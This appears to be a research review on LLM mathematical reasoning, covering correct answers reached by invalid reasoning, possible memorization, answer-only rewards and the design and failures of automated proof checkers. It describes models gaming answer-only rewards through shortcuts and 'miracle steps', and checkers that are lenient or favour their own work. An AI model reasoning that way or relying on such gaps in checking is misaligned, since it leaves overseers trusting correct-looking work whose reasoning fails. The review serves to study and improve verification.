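Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined correct answers from a small Qwen model, which they had trained with a reward for correct final answers only. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of error types, and four PhD students with advanced mathematical training then classified the solutions by hand. They counted six types:

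| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without excluding x = 0, but the solution is x = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3 and states a rule for every n, which happens to be true | 21 |
| Miracle step | After some confused algebra, writes the correct x = 1003 with no reason | 21 |
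| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which is the case that gives the maximum | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

Most of these errors are flaws from earlier sections that happen to lead to a correct answer. Neglected preconditions and overgeneralization leave out cases, while unverified assumptions and miracle steps are unproved claims.

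Competition questions often ask for a single number computed from the result, so a wrong result can still give the correct answer. In one of Mang and colleagues' examples, a solution finds a probability of 9/20 when the true value is 7/22. The question asks for the numerator plus the denominator, which is 29 either way.

In another solution, the Qwen model reached the correct answer only because of a symmetry in the problem. The question describes a process that reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up 2 units and reflects it in the y-axis. After six applications the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The model undid six single steps instead of six full applications, so it went back only two applications. But the process sends (x, y) to (−x, 2 − y), so applying it twice returns every point to its original position, and going back two applications gives the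 same point as going back six. The model's intermediate results were still wrong. It put the point at (7, −1) after five applications instead of (7, 3), so a checker who recalculated that position would have found the error.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, give an example that resembles the rectangle problem. The question asks for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if f(x) = ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B assumed that f(0) = 1, f(1/2) = −1 and f(1) = 1. It solved for the coefficients, got 8x² − 8x + 1, checked that this polynomial meets the condition, and answered 17. The answer is correct, but the solution shows only that 17 is possible. To show that nothing larger is possible, one can write the coefficients in terms of the same three values:

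a = 2f(0) − 4f(1/2) + 2f(1)

b = −3f(0) + 4f(1/2) − f(1)

c = f(0)

Each value of f is between −1 and 1, so |a| and |b| are at most 8 and |c| is at most 1, for a total of at most 17.

### Do miracle steps come from memory?

Some solutions contain almost no mathematics before the answer. Wang and colleagues show one that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B wrote for a question from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Answers on this exam are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The solution has headings for steps such as deriving and simplifying a formula, but the formula never appears. The solution ends with the correct answer, 245.

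Mang and colleagues suspect that models often remember such answers from their training data. To test this, they had the small Qwen model give a final answer without reasoning, and collected its 64 most likely guesses. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems with miracle steps and 63% for problems with the other five types.

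Blind guessing can't explain these results. On the AIME, 64 different random guesses would include the answer only 6.4% of the time. Mang and colleagues also argue that the problems are too hard for the model to solve without writing out its reasoning, because even with written reasoning it solved fewer than 20% of them on a single attempt. That argument applies to the AIME and other olympiad-style questions, but their four benchmarks also include easier questions.

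Educated guessing is harder to rule out. One AIME question in the probe asks how many of the numbers from 1 to 2024 have a certain property. The answer is 809, almost exactly two fifths of 2024. The model's guesses included 1012, 506 and 1518, which are a half, a quarter and three quarters of 2024. A model that tries simple fractions of 2024 will soon reach 809 without remembering the answer. Two of the guesses, 1012 and 1518, can't be AIME answers because they are above 999.

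Memorization is a better explanation for the answer 245. The derivation that Llama skipped leads to the fraction 16,341,804/4,084,441, and the question asks for the last three digits of the sum of the numerator and denominator, which nobody could estimate. The question had been public for more than two years when Meta released the model. Still, Wang and colleagues drew up to 256 solutions per problem, so a few answers were likely correct by chance.

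The gap between 83% and 63% also doesn't settle whether the model remembered the answers. A solution counts as a miracle step only if its reasoning fails but it still reaches the right answer, so the model must have got the answer some other way. We would expect a high figure whether the model remembered the answer or estimated it. The sample is also small. If the probe used the problems behind the 21 miracle steps in the table, the 20-point gap amounts to about four problems. Mang and colleagues call the link with memorization correlational. Changing the numbers in each problem would be a stronger test, because a model that relied on memory would tend to give the old answer.

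### How often correct answers rest on invalid reasoning

The highest rates of correct answers with flawed solutions come from hard problems and early 2025 models. In Mahdavi and colleagues' study of olympiad shortlist problems, the five models correctly answered between 31% and 63% of the questions that had a final answer. The solution was fully correct for 14.3% of o3-mini's correct answers, 12.5% of o1's and none of the other three models'. The study doesn't give the counts, but these percentages would fit two sound solutions out of 14 and one out of 8, so the exact values mean little.

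Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, found a lower rate on a wider range of problems. They took 204 problems from Chinese and international olympiads and an online collection, and had DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, write the solutions. Graduate students with competition experience judged the reasoning in three rounds of review. The models correctly answered 117 of the 146 questions that had a final answer, but only 58 of those solutions (49.6%) had sound reasoning. The share was 54% for preliminary rounds of the Chinese olympiad and 58% for the online collection. None of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning.

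The main error was a logical fallacy in 59.8% of the flawed solutions and a guess in 34.1%. In the paper's introduction, 57.7% is the share of solutions from the online collection that were flawed, but in its results table, 57.7% is the share of correct answers with sound reasoning. The table's version fits the other counts.

Wang and colleagues reviewed solutions by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Math models and also found more correct answers with unsound reasoning on harder problems. On the AIME, the general-purpose Llama models had a higher rate of such answers than the models specialized in mathematics. Even Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had a lower rate than Llama-3.1-70B, which skipped more steps and made more logical errors. Sampling more solutions and choosing the one that a reward model scored highest increased the number of correct answers, but didn't remove those with unsound reasoning.

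Mang and colleagues tested four leading models from 2025 on 32 questions, with one attempt at each. Annotators found invalid reasoning in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. The researchers chose questions that the small Qwen model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with valid reasoning. Shortcuts probably work on such questions more often than on most, so these are not general rates. The annotators noted that o4-mini wrote very short solutions, which may have raised its rate.

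One of the 32 questions asks how many pairs of positive numbers a and b satisfy

(1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab

Claude Sonnet 4 found by trial one pair (a, b) that solved the equation, failed to find another, and concluded that there was only one. The conclusion was right, but failing to find another pair doesn't prove that none exists. A proof can use the fact that the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. The three factors are therefore at least 2√(2a), 4√b and 2√(2ab), so their product is at least 32ab. The two sides of the equation can be equal only if the two terms in each factor are equal, which forces a = 1/2 and b = 1.

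The most recent figures come from *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), which measures "solution hacking" in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The term means reaching a correct answer through a shortcut, such as a guess or a numerical search, instead of the reasoning that the question was meant to test. Across recent models, the paper attributes between 8.2% and 44.1% of correct answers to shortcuts, with 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 11.0% for Kimi K3. The share of solutions with shortcuts rose with difficulty, from 2.2% on common problems to 28.3% on olympiad problems.

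Some shortcuts are valid reasoning. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, the task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, which is about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it avoids the intended number theory. But the solution is valid. A number has only one prime factorization, so no other six primes could have the same product.

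The 2026 figures may therefore overstate how often the reasoning is invalid, but the automated detector that produced them also missed many shortcuts. On 300 solutions that experts with PhDs had labelled, it found only 61% of the shortcuts they had identified. The experts labelled 45.9% of the mathematics solutions in that sample as hacks, but Ren and colleagues had chosen the sample to include many suspicious solutions.

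### A step checker for these solutions

Guo, Yang and colleagues also built ParaStepVerifier, a step checker meant to find flawed reasoning in solutions and proofs. It splits a solution into steps and sends each one to a language model in a separate call. Each call includes the problem and the whole solution, but the model must decide whether that particular step follows from the ones before it. The prompt lists errors to look for, including guessing and circular reasoning. If the model rejects any step, the program rejects the solution.

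To see which parts of this design helped, the researchers also tested versions without the error list and versions that judged the whole solution at once. They used the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of rejected solutions that were flawed and the share of flawed solutions that the checker rejected.

| Model used as checker | Whole solution, no list | Separate steps, no list | Whole solution, with list | Separate steps, with list |
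|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9 | 57.6 | 66.7 | 74.3 |
| o1-mini | 60.8 | 68.6 | 65.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8 | 71.6 | 77.1 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9 | 73.7 | 82.8 | 83.4 |

The error list helped three of the four models more than the division into steps did. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained almost nothing from the division once it had the list, and did slightly worse with the division alone.

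These scores are less impressive than they look, because most of the solutions were flawed. On the 146 questions with a final answer, 88 solutions had unsound reasoning, so a checker that rejected every solution would get an F1 score of about 75. Checking each step separately also gives the model more chances to reject a solution, so some of the improvement may come from greater strictness, which the F1 score doesn't separate from better judgement.

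### What a reward for answers teaches a model

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. When the reward depends only on the final answer, a correct answer gets 1 and anything else gets 0.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a hard problem. Five are sound and correct, 15 are unsound but correct, and 80 give the wrong answer. All 20 correct attempts receive the same reward, so three quarters of the attempts that training reinforces are unsound. An attempt that reaches the correct answer through a miracle step gets full reward, even though a careful attempt with a small slip in its last line gets none.

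Wang and colleagues point out that developers of many training sets keep any solution with the right final answer. Some process reward models are trained on step labels that also depend on the answer, because they record whether a model can reach it from a given step. A model that has memorized the answer may reach it even from a wrong step.

Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that answer-only rewards also explain why models so often invent facts, but they offer this only as a conjecture.

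Mang and colleagues replaced the reward of 0 or 1 for the final answer with a score for the whole solution, and kept the rest of the training the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point marking scheme for each training problem, and a small model learned to score solutions against it. The researchers then gave each trained model 1,024 attempts at each problem on the 2024 AIME. The share of problems with at least one attempt that was correct and, in Gemini's judgement, sound rose from 26.7% with the answer-only reward to 62.6% with the new one.

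The mix of errors also changed. Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the outcome rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer solutions with more room for small slips. In one example, the new model correctly derived the symmetry in the moving-point question, then miscalculated a coordinate in an optional check at the end. The study counts this slip as an error, but the argument before it still establishes the answer.

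The 71% figure probably overstates the improvement. The error counts exclude solutions that Gemini gave full marks under the marking scheme. Because training pushed the new model towards full marks, more of its flawed solutions may have been excluded.

The change is much smaller in the human labels. Annotators found invalid reasoning in 152 of 403 correct answers (38%) from the model with the answer-only reward, and in 153 of 457 (33%) from the model with the new reward. This difference could be due to chance. In this sample, the model with the new reward produced more correct answers with sound reasoning (304, compared with 251), but about as many with invalid reasoning.

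Instructions can also reduce shortcuts without retraining. Ren and colleagues told a model to avoid them and to abstain if it couldn't derive an answer. On a set of hard mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 50.6% to 37.3%. The share of problems with a correct answer and no detected shortcut fell less, from 41.2% to 35.2%, so the model also lost some legitimate solutions.

### Does a known answer make a checker lenient?

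Scoring by the final answer misses every solution in which invalid reasoning leads to a correct answer, because the score doesn't depend on the reasoning. A checker who reads the reasoning may also become more lenient after learning that the answer is correct, but that claim needs its own evidence.

In Guo, Yang and colleagues' data, 40% of all solutions to questions with a final answer were sound, compared with 50% of those with the correct answer. A checker who is unsure about a step could therefore reasonably be slightly more lenient when the final answer is correct. On the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, however, a correct answer was no evidence of sound reasoning.

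A similar leniency, called "fallacy oversight", is one of the known biases that *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tests for in language models used as judges. A judge with this bias ignores logical errors and considers only whether the final result is correct. But a judge may also miss a fallacy because it is bad at logic. To show that the correct answer caused the oversight, a test must compare judgements of the same reasoning made with and without knowing that the answer is correct.

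Other information can sway a judge, even against its own evidence. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an AI judge assessed whether a program had moved a database correctly. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but still failed the run after seeing a false verdict from a supposed expert. The false verdict made the judge too strict, however, and the task wasn't mathematical.

Mang and colleagues' check of Gemini 2.5 Pro is more relevant, and its results don't suggest that Gemini was lenient. Gemini had the reference answer, and every solution it judged had reached that answer. It accepted only 9 of the 304 solutions that humans considered unsound, and it wrongly rejected 93 of the 555 sound ones. But the prompt included descriptions of the six error types and an instruction to explain how a flawed process could still give the right answer, which probably made Gemini stricter.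 Mang and colleagues also didn't have Gemini judge the same solutions without the answer for comparison.

Ren and colleagues avoided this possible problem by hiding the reference answer from their detector. The detector still missed 39% of the shortcuts experts had identified, but that rate isn't comparable to Gemini's result because the two studies looked for different things.

A direct experiment would give the same flawed solutions to two groups of checkers and tell only one group that the final answers were correct. It should also include sound solutions, since this information might make checkers accept more solutions of both kinds. Comparing flawed solutions that have correct answers with flawed solutions that have wrong ones would not be enough, because checkers can reject a wrong answer without judging the method. For example, they can reject 13/34 = 1/4, which comes from cancelling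 the 3s, by working out both sides.

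## Does checking every step catch more than reading the whole argument?

Automated step-by-step checking tends to accept fewer flawed proofs than reading the whole argument, but it also rejects correct proofs more often. Which effect is larger depends on the model, its instructions and what it is given when it judges a step.

Few experiments fully separate the two methods. A checker that labels every step usually has the complete proof in its prompt, so it could detect a missing case if it checked for one. A checker told to judge the whole proof may still go through it line by line. The experiments mostly vary whether the model must give a verdict on each step and whether it judges each step in a separate call.

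### Labelling every step

Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify to test checkers on the kind of proof that strong models write. They took 80 problems from ten olympiads, all from 2024 or later, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them in numbered steps. After removing unsuitable responses, they had 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Annotators, most with advanced graduate training, labelled every step, and each label went through three rounds of review. Labelling and review took more than 500 hours. The annotators marked 780 steps (42%) as incorrect. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

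GPT-5 did best of the 29 checkers in the study, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on single steps. The weakest checkers accepted nearly every step. Process reward models also did badly. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B was among the best checkers on ProcessBench, an older collection of mostly short-answer problems where the task is to find the first wrong step. On the same task in Hard2Verify, its score fell from 78.3 to 37.3, where the score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on sound and on flawed solutions. Hard2Verify's problems are harder, more of them are open-ended, and stronger models wrote the solutions, any of which could have contributed to the drop.

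Pandit and colleagues also tested whether labelling every step helps a checker find the first error. They asked 23 language models for the first wrong step in each solution. They then had the same models label every step, and took the first step that each model labelled as wrong. These are the results for six of the models:

| Checker | Balanced accuracy, asked for first error | Balanced accuracy, labels every step | Harmonic mean, asked for first error | Harmonic mean, labels every step |
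|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.6 | 76.7 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 66.1 | 52.5 | 62.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 46.1 | 66.4 | 45.3 | 57.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.5 | 60.8 | 39.3 | 38.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 59.2 | 58.9 | 45.2 | 33.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.4 | 50.7 | 2.5 | 7.3 |

Balanced accuracy rose for 19 of the 23 models, but the harmonic mean rose for only 12 and fell for 11. The two measures diverged for Seed-OSS-36B, a lenient checker that became more lenient when it labelled every step. Its figures imply that it then passed about 98% of the sound solutions instead of 88%, but found the first error in only about 20% of the flawed ones instead of 30%. Pandit and colleagues suggest that the labels force a model to inspect each step more closely, which helps only if the model is good at judging steps.

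More reasoning also helped. GPT-OSS-120B's harmonic mean on single steps rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. A majority vote over as many as 16 quick readings by GPT-OSS-20B made almost no difference, as we would expect if the quick readings tend to miss the same errors.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer results on the same benchmark are mixed. GPT-5.4 mini found around 90% of the flawed steps when researchers counted a step as wrong if the model flagged it in any of eight readings, a rule that also adds false alarms. Small models remained weak. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) describes a method that controls how strict a model is by adjusting its internal activations. With it, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored only 33.4 out of 100 on Hard2Verify, though this was still higher than the 14-billion-parameter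 version's score.

### Strict checks fail sound proofs

Naik and colleagues compared three sets of instructions for checking olympiad proofs that humans had graded. One set gave the checker minimal guidance, one gave it a scoring rubric, and one, called GIMO, told it to check the proof strictly, step by step. They tested two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four smaller open-weight models.

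GIMO brought false acceptance close to zero for most of the models. It also made them reject many sound proofs, and for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, balanced accuracy dropped by 27.3%. Naik and colleagues suggest this may be because a model working step by step misses structure elsewhere in the proof that would resolve a local doubt. For example, the proof that √2 is irrational starts by assuming that a and b have no common factor and later shows that both are even. A checker who looked only at those two lines would report an inconsistency without seeing that the proof works by contradiction.

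This explanation is a conjecture. The GIMO prompt is both stricter and more detailed about steps than the other two, so the experiment can't separate the effect of strictness from the effect of detail.

False alarms also add up over a long proof, which could have the same effect without any misunderstanding of structure. A checker that wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, independently of one another, fails about 64% of sound 20-step proofs, since 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. Now suppose that one of the 20 steps is flawed, and that the checker catches a flawed step 80% of the time. To accept this proof, it has to miss the flaw and raise no false alarm on the other 19 steps, which has a probability of

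0.2 × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.075

The checker therefore rejects more than 92% of these flawed proofs, sometimes for the wrong reason, but its balanced accuracy is only about 64%. A whole-proof reader who accepts 90% of sound proofs and rejects 70% of flawed ones would score 80%.

If the checker's errors were independent, it could reject only about 0.5% of sound steps and still accept 90% of sound 20-step proofs. Its errors are probably not independent, so the limit is likely somewhat higher. A checker that doesn't know a convention, for example, may object every time a proof uses it, which concentrates its false alarms in a few proofs.

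The same strict prompt, GIMO, can help a checker that is too lenient. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) tests it on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. Under a general-purpose prompt, the model accepted almost every sound proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were sound. Under GIMO, that share rose to 58%, and the model still accepted 87% of the sound proofs. But on 19 hard questions with numerical answers, GIMO cut the model's acceptance rate for correct answers from 75% to 16%. Some of those solutions may have deserved rejection for invalid reasoning.

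They also had a model split each proof into steps, judge the steps independently and combine the verdicts. This is the same general design as ParaStepVerifier, but here it didn't improve performance. The two studies used different proofs, and most of the solutions in the ParaStepVerifier study were flawed, which favoured a strict checker.

A checker can also judge a whole proof correctly without understanding the mathematics. On a set of proofs with human grades, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues tried a rule that accepts a proof only if it contains a row of three hyphens and does not contain the word "triangle". The rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It works because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, separate sections with hyphens. A test that requires the checker to locate the error is much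 harder to pass with such a rule.

Checkers can also combine both kinds of reading. Naik and colleagues built a panel of 12 calls to the same model. Five use a general grading prompt, and seven each use a specialized prompt, one of which checks the proof step by step. The panel accepts a proof if at least eight calls do, so the step-by-step check cannot fail a proof by itself. On one of the three datasets, the panel raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of the frontier models. It reduced both false acceptance and false rejection.

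### Making each step name its sources

Other methods change what the checker has to write down before it judges a step. Sun's checker expands each step, lists what the step relies on, and records every outside theorem with a proof or a precise citation. To reject a step as flawed, it must identify a specific error, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem. It then re-examines the objection in case the author was only following an unstated convention.

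Sun tested this on 21 research-level proofs by AI systems, nearly all of them from the First Proof project or from attempts at its problems. Experts had judged 11 valid and 10 invalid. To get credit for an invalid proof, a checker had to find the flaw as well as reject the proof. The figures are averages over three trials:

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) |
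|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof, strict instructions | 7.3 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Sun's checker | 8 | 10 |

Sun's checker was the only one to reject every invalid proof, but it also rejected three valid ones. Two of these were proofs of the same problem, and both divide by the diagonal entries of a matrix described in the problem as positive semi-definite. The checker rejected them because such a matrix can have zeros on its diagonal. Experts in the area take for granted that the entries are positive.

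Plain sentence-by-sentence checking also got 18 of the 21 right. Naming sources caught one more invalid proof but wrongly rejected one more valid proof, too small a difference to show that it helps. Reading the proofs in small pieces may account for most of the gain over the whole-proof checkers. Sun, the paper's only author, also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right when asked in a single prompt to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects that Gemini's training included public discussion of these problems. That is possible, but the result also means these proofs can't show that step-by-step checking is necessary.

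Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, provide better evidence about unproved claims. Their system rewrites a solution as a series of states, each listing what the argument has established and what it still has to find. Every change from one state to the next needs a citation, a computation or a fact from the problem statement. If the author has assumed without saying so that x is not zero, the assumption should appear as a new entry with no support.

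In a test on 95 proofs with planted errors, judges that examined the rewritten steps caught 94.7% of the errors, compared with 83.2% for judges that read the whole proof. The 11-proof difference came entirely from hidden premises, where the share caught rose from 62.5% to 90.6%, and fabricated citations, where it rose from 90% to 100%. The two methods did equally well on arithmetic errors and misapplied theorems. Saldivar and Slivinski had predicted this pattern, reasoning that a wrong number is as visible in ordinary prose as in a list of changes.

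The errors were planted, so the rates may differ for mistakes that models make on their own. On 185 expert-level questions, the system certified 105 answers, of which 91.4% were correct. Judges that read the whole answer were about as accurate when they accepted a similar number of answers, but they made mistakes on different questions. Running both could therefore catch errors that either would miss alone.

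Saldivar and Slivinski also identify errors that their system cannot catch. If the first state misreads "at most" as "at least", every later step may still be valid. An error can also be spread over several steps, as when a term gradually changes its meaning and no single change looks wrong.

### Restructuring the proof before checking it

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, reorganize a proof into blocks instead of checking the author's own steps. Each block is like a small lemma, with its premises, its conclusion and a proof in ordinary language. The procedure has five stages:

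1. A language model translates the proof into blocks and records which blocks rely on which others. These dependencies must not form a loop.
2. The model can compare the blocks with the original proof and correct any differences.
3. It checks each block separately, on the assumption that the blocks it relies on are correct.
4. Another call to the model reviews all the objections and decides which are serious enough to count, at a level of strictness that the user chooses.
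5. The system repeats the process several times and accepts the proof only if every run accepts it.

Placing an earlier result next to the step that uses it can help a checker find an error spread over several steps, as happened with a solution to problem 6 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The solution proves that a set S cannot contain both a number and its negative, but a later lemma uses this as though it meant that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. In the original solution, the two statements are far enough apart that a reader may not compare them. In the rewritten version, the earlier result appears next to the lemma, and the checker detected the difference.

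On Hard2Verify, Barkallah and colleagues compared the block method with a single call that labels every step, using GPT-5.4 mini for both. With eight runs each, the two methods found about the same share of flawed steps, but the block method flagged 28% fewer sound steps per proof. When the task was only to say whether a whole proof contained an error, the block method found more of the flawed proofs but was not consistently more precise.

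They also tried removing parts of the method. Giving the model the rewritten proof and asking for all the errors in one call still worked better than labelling the steps of the original. Checking the original steps in separate calls did worse than the full method, whether or not each call included the rest of the solution. So part of the benefit seems to come from making premises and dependencies explicit, not from dividing the work into many small checks.

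Errors in research mathematics are harder to catch. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers whose authors had later corrected a total of 109 errors. After eight runs, the block method caught more of these errors than ordinary whole-paper checking, but both still missed roughly 40%.

They also used 16 proofs from the second round of First Proof, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. With GPT-5.5, one run of the block method found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for a checker that read the original proof. About three quarters of each method's objections were right (77% and 76%). The gap of 12 percentage points is only about three errors, so a larger test could easily give a different figure.

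The translation is a weak point because the model may repair a gap while rewriting the proof. Comparing the translation with the original is meant to prevent this, but the same model makes the comparison. An accurate translation of a circular argument would also break the rule against loops, so the model must either expose the loop or remove it without saying so. The published scores don't show how often each happens.

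### Does skill at solving predict skill at checking?

Models that are better at solving problems are generally better checkers, but not always by much. In Hard2Verify, the ranking of models as checkers roughly follows their ability to solve hard problems. Naik and colleagues found that much smaller models came within about 10 percentage points of frontier models in balanced accuracy, but gave different verdicts on the same proof more often.

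Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, tested whether models assess solutions more accurately for problems they can solve themselves. GPT-4 and GPT-5, in the role of mathematics tutors, tried to solve 800 school and competition problems from ProcessBench. Separately, they looked for the first error in a written solution to each problem. On the competition problems, GPT-5 judged 70.5% of the solutions correctly when it had solved the problem itself, and 24.6% when it had not. The gaps were similar for GPT-5 on the school problems and for GPT-4 on both sets.

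This pattern does not by itself show that solving a problem helps a model to check it, because a checker with no skill could produce the same pattern. The two models correctly judged 73% to 97% of the sound solutions and only 4.7% to 10% of the flawed ones. Suppose a checker always answers "no error", and 70 of 100 easy problems come with a sound solution but only 30 of 100 hard ones do. The checker is right on 70% of the easy problems and 30% of the hard ones. If it can solve only the easy problems, solving a problem will seem to predict checking it correctly.

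The low scores on flawed solutions are also suspect. Pandit and colleagues' figures imply that GPT-5 found the first error in at least 62% of flawed solutions to much harder problems. One of Zhang and colleagues' own examples suggests an explanation. GPT-4 described exactly the mistake that the human annotator had marked, but called it step 3 instead of step 2. ProcessBench numbers steps from 0, so a model that counted from 1 would be off by one every time. If this happened often, the scores mostly measure whether the model numbered steps the way ProcessBench does. GPT-5's reported 30.5% success rate on the competition problems is also implausibly low.

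Hard2Verify gives a more reliable comparison. Checking was easier than solving, at least for the three models that wrote its solutions. On almost every problem, each model labelled a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly. A checker that accepted every step would have got the same share for both, so the models must have recognized some of their own mistakes.

### Does a checker share the author's blind spots?

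If one model writes a proof and then checks it, it may make the same mistake twice. *QED*, which describes a system that writes and checks research-level proofs, reports that this happened in the developers' early attempts. They used the same model for both jobs, in separate calls so that the checker couldn't see the prover's working, but the checker still often missed subtle flaws. The developers give no rates.

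Their later results look much better. The finished system used GPT-5.5 both to write and to check most of its proofs. GPT-5.5 accepted 17 of the 214 proofs it wrote and checked, and the mathematicians who had supplied the problems agreed with all 17 verdicts. By then, before looking at individual steps, the checker compared the theorem in the proof with the original problem word by word, confirmed that the proof addressed every part, and tested the plan of the argument for loops and missing branches. The model writing the proof also had to mark the hardest original steps and write them out in full detail.

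None of the 17 proofs the checker accepted contained errors, but the true share of bad proofs among those it accepts could still be as high as about 16% at the usual 95% confidence level. The system solved only 5 of 18 research projects, so many of the 17 proofs probably concern the same few problems and aren't independent tests. The checker also rejected 92% of the proofs, so it may have avoided accepting bad ones partly by being strict, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 197 rejected proofs were sound.

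Hard2Verify shows some signs that models favour their own solutions when checking them. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions, but only 85% of those in GPT-5's. It also caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other models'. But GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, so those errors may be harder to see. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare equally skilled checkers on the same proofs that only one of them had written.

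Using a different model as the checker is a sensible precaution, but the two models may still make the same mistakes. Even models from different companies can misstate an obscure theorem in the same way. This is particularly dangerous for step-by-step checking, because the checker is likely to accept the flawed step each time.

### What formal proof settles

A proof assistant such as Lean removes most of these uncertainties. It checks every inference by the same fixed rules, however familiar the step looks, and rejects a proof that has a missing case, a circular argument, or a step asserted without justification.

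Translating an ordinary proof into a formal language is difficult. According to Barkallah and colleagues, formal libraries still lack much of what modern research needs, and formalizing a research result can take experts months or years even with AI assistance. Translation also causes false rejections. LeanSide, a tool that translates students' proofs into Lean, rarely passed a flawed proof. But Guo and colleagues found that it failed 15 of 56 fully correct proofs (27%), marking 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete.

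Lean can't check whether the formal statement is the intended one, as in the dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture. Suppose someone formalizes a theorem about natural numbers and mistakenly requires n to be both greater than 5 and less than 3. No number meets both conditions, so Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. In a long formalization, two incompatible conditions may be hidden in separate definitions.

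Saldivar and Slivinski argue that better tools will not remove this problem, because someone still has to decide what an informal statement means. To decide that, they have to read the whole argument, even after a machine has checked every step.

### Which method suits which flaw

Most of the studies report one score for all errors, so we often have to infer from how a method works which flaws it catches. The table gives the evidence for each match.

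| Flaw | Methods that should help | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved claim presented as obvious | Make each step name its sources | Measured for planted hidden premises: 90.6% caught, against 62.5% for whole-proof reading |
| Missing case | Compare the cases with the statement; formal proof | Inference for the comparison; formal proof rules out the flaw if the formal statement is right |
| Circular argument | Draw the dependencies between blocks; formal proof | Inference for the blocks, with no separate score for this flaw; Lean rejects circular proofs |
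| Error spread over several steps | Put each earlier result next to the step that uses it; formal proof | One worked example for the blocks; inference that formal proof forces a fixed meaning on each term |
| Right answer, invalid reasoning | Strict step checks; compare the last line with the question | Measured for step checks with an error list, but on mostly flawed solutions; inference for the comparison |

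More verdicts on individual steps are unlikely to be enough to catch a missing case or a circular argument, because a prompt to judge only whether each step is correct includes neither a list of cases nor a record of which steps depend on which.

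## Which flaws do mathematicians and students catch in short proofs?

In the main studies, research mathematicians rejected every short argument that contained a clear mistake, while undergraduates working without help rejected only about half of them. The flaw students missed most often was circular reasoning. However, several mathematicians also rejected a proof that the researchers considered sound, and the mathematicians disagreed about arguments that left something out.

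The evidence is limited. Three of the studies used the same four arguments, none more than nine lines long, and no study was designed to test whether readers catch missing cases or errors spread over several steps.

### Six short arguments

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, used four answers from a take-home test in a "transition" course, where American undergraduates learn to write proofs. Each answer tries to prove that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n, for any positive integer n. The theorem is true, but Selden and Selden accept only the second of these answers as a proof:

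- The muddled argument treats odd and even values of n² separately, although this has nothing to do with multiples of 3. It uses n for two different numbers in one equation and contains an algebra slip.
- The proof by contradiction supposes that n is not a multiple of 3, so it has the form 3k + 1 or 3k + 2. The square of either form is one more than a multiple of 3.
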